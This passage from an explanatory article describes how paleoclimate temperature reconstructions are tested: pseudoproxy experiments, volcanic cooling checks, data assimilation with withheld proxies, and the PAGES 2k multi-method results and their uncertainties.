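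The link can also change while the trees respond exactly as before. Anchukaitis and Smerdon (2022), in *Progress and uncertainties in global and hemispheric temperature reconstructions*, note that most long annual proxies record summer or growing-season temperature. Over northern land, summer and annual temperatures have a correlation below 0.5. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit affect the seasons differently, so a relationship between summer and annual temperature that holds for a century may not hold for a millennium. (Smerdon is the climatologist who tested the Lasso on degraded thermometer records.)

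Data processing can cause a similar problem. Trees grow differently as they age, and removing that growth trend from the data can also remove slow changes in climate. A score based on a few decades would hardly reflect the loss.

One precaution is to exclude suspicious proxies. Of the 38 proxies that passed a screening against local temperature, the 25-proxy reconstruction leaves out 13 with undesirable properties, such as much greater variability in the early centuries than in the calibration period. This removes some proxies whose behaviour obviously changed, but could also discard one that correctly recorded a more variable climate.

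### Testing a method in a simulated climate

Schmidt and colleagues compared RegEM with the Lasso in a pseudoproxy experiment, in which researchers add noise to temperatures from a climate model and try to recover the model's temperatures in earlier centuries. Because every simulated temperature is known, the validation period can last for centuries.

*Selection of optimal proxy locations for temperature field reconstructions using evolutionary algorithms*, for example, takes temperatures from a simulation of 850–2005 at 569 grid points that contain real proxy sites. More demanding experiments add realistic noise. Nilsen and colleagues put the usual signal-to-noise ratio of real proxies at 0.25 to 0.5, measured in standard deviations, which corresponds to correlations of 0.24 to 0.45 with the local climate.

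Nilsen and colleagues used random temperature fields instead of a climate model so they could control the persistence. They tested BARCAST, a Bayesian method that assumes temperature follows an AR(1) process, on targets with long memory. In some settings the reconstruction had the target's long memory, but in others it looked more like an AR(1) process. A reconstruction can therefore take on the persistence that its method assumes, and they warn that both the estimates and their confidence intervals may then be biased.

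These experiments are only as informative as the simulated data are realistic. The simulated temperatures that Schmidt and colleagues used were smoother than real ones. McShane and Wyner also found that direct dependence in the simulated temperatures died out after two years instead of four, and that the simulated proxies had a very different range of correlations with hemispheric temperature. In 2010, Smerdon and colleagues found errors in the climate-model data behind two earlier pseudoproxy studies, and concluded that results based on those data were either invalid or needed reinterpretation.

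McShane and Wyner ran their Bayesian model on the simulated data, although they consider those data unlike the real world. The model performed about as well as RegEM, the method that Schmidt and colleagues favoured, and its uncertainty bands generally contained the true temperatures. McShane and Wyner take this as a sign that the bands are not too wide. This is useful evidence, but it comes from a single set of simulated data.

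Nilsen and colleagues add that most pseudoproxy studies have reused the same few simulations and kept the number of proxies constant through time, although the real network shrinks further back in time. Most importantly, the usual design gives each pseudoproxy the same relationship to temperature throughout. Good results show that a method can work if that relationship is constant, but they don't show that it was constant for real trees and sediments.

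### Evidence from before thermometers

Some tests use events or records from the earlier centuries themselves. Large volcanic eruptions cool northern summers, and researchers can identify and date many of them from sulphate in ice cores. A good reconstruction should therefore show cooling after a major eruption. Anchukaitis and Smerdon averaged each of five reconstructions over the 12 largest eruptions since 1400. Those based on the density of wood formed late in the growing season showed abrupt cooling. Two others, one based mainly on ring width and the other on a mixture of proxies, did not.

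Ring width responds weakly and late to volcanic cooling. A reconstruction could have this fault and still score decently on decades of thermometer data, but checking it against known eruptions exposes the problem. That check tests only the response over a few years, however. A reconstruction could capture the cooling after every eruption and still get the average temperature of the twelfth century wrong.

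Withheld proxies are another source of evidence, and they suit reconstructions made by data assimilation, which combines a climate model with proxies. The method starts from the model's estimate, predicts what each proxy should show, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the proxy's value. In the simplest case, with a proxy expressed in degrees, the size of the move is

(model error variance) / (model error variance + proxy error variance)

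times the difference between them. With variances of 0.09 and 0.27, for instance, the estimate moves a quarter of the way. The analyst can leave out some proxies, run the assimilation on the rest, and check whether the result predicts the omitted ones in 1300 as well as in 1900. Repeating the test with persistent noise in place of the proxies used would show how much of the agreement comes from the climate model or from persistence.

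Passing the test would show that the proxies shared a signal in 1300, which a comparison with thermometer records can't show. The signal might still reflect rainfall rather than temperature, or noise common to neighbouring sites, and the test can't confirm how many degrees the temperature changed.

In *Patterns of centennial to millennial Holocene climate variation*, Shuman (2024) tests pairs of independent reconstructions covering the last 7,000 years in and around North America against noise. After removing the long trends, Shuman accepts a variation as climatic only if the two reconstructions correlate more strongly than random series with the same balance of slow and fast variation. Some such test is clearly necessary, because when Shuman smoothed white noise and sampled it as sparsely as a typical sediment core, the result looked like many real records, and 95% of the correlations between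 unrelated series fell between −0.29 and 0.30. At least two patterns were distinguishable from noise, including an anomaly between 5,600 and 5,000 years ago, but all the variations were small.

### Where reconstructions since 2011 agree

More recent projects have often used several methods instead of choosing one. In *Consistent multidecadal variability in global temperature reconstructions and simulations*, the PAGES 2k Consortium (2019), an international group of climate researchers, applied seven methods to one collection of proxies. The seven global reconstructions, each 2,000 years long, rise and fall together over periods of several decades and match climate-model simulations at that timescale. The largest warming trends lasting 20 years or more all occurred in the second half of the twentieth century.

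*Holocene global mean surface temperature, a multi-method reconstruction approach* pools five methods because its authors had no objective way to tell which was most accurate. McShane and Wyner found much the same problem with their 27 models. Pooling gives a range that reflects the uncertainty better than choosing one method does, but it doesn't correct an error that all the methods share.

Büntgen, Allen and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of decision-making in tree ring-based climate reconstructions*, measured how much analysts' decisions affect a reconstruction. Fifteen groups worked separately from the same tree-ring data. The average of their reconstructions correlated at 0.79 with measured temperatures over 1794–2016, and it showed cooling after large eruptions and strong warming from the 1980s. Yet the individual reconstructions differed in their mean, variance and persistence,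 so a good match with thermometers left important features of past temperatures unsettled.

Agreement between published reconstructions is also limited evidence, because reconstructions that use many of the same proxies share those proxies' errors. *The Extratropical Northern Hemisphere Temperature Reconstruction during the Last Millennium* reports correlations of at least 0.6 with earlier reconstructions after 30-year smoothing. Chance alone is unlikely to explain these correlations, since the 974 years compared contain about 32 separate 30-year periods, and the usual 5% significance threshold for a correlation across that many periods is about 0.35. Shared proxies remain a possible explanation, and Anchukaitis and Smerdon suspect that they explain much of the agreement among the PAGES 2k methods.

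Agreement between different kinds of proxy is more convincing, because trees, corals and sediments have different faults. Emile-Geay, McKay and colleagues (2017), in *A global multiproxy database for temperature reconstructions of the Common Era*, assembled the collection of 692 records that the PAGES 2k reconstructions draw on. Nearly half of the records correlate significantly with measured temperature, and averages from different kinds of record show broadly similar patterns on land and at sea.

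Anchukaitis and Smerdon still think that the 2019 uncertainty bands are too narrow, especially for the first millennium. The reconstruction uses up to 210 annual records, but only 22 of them reach back to the year 500, and the bands hardly widen as the number of records falls. The bands mainly reflect differences between methods and leave out much of the uncertainty due to changes in the number, location and type of proxies. Anchukaitis and Smerdon also criticise the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for featuring this single reconstruction in its 2021 report, when earlier reports had compared ten or more.

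The best-supported conclusion is that the late twentieth century was warmer than any other period of the last thousand years, at least for northern summers. Nearly all the reconstructions that Anchukaitis and Smerdon reviewed support it, and McShane and Wyner's 80% probability for the warmest decade supports it less strongly. According to Future Earth's *New Papers Show Recent Warming Events Are Unmatched* (2019), a companion to the PAGES 2k study also found that recent warming is happening across the globe to a degree unmatched in 2,000 years.

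The size of earlier changes is much less certain. Reconstructions still disagree about how warm the medieval period was, how much temperatures varied from century to century, and whether there was a long cooling trend before industrialisation. Anchukaitis and Smerdon therefore reject the claim that early and recent reconstructions hardly differ. They are most confident in reconstructions of summer temperatures over northern land during the last millennium, and of tropical Indo-Pacific sea temperatures during the last few centuries, for which corals provide good records.
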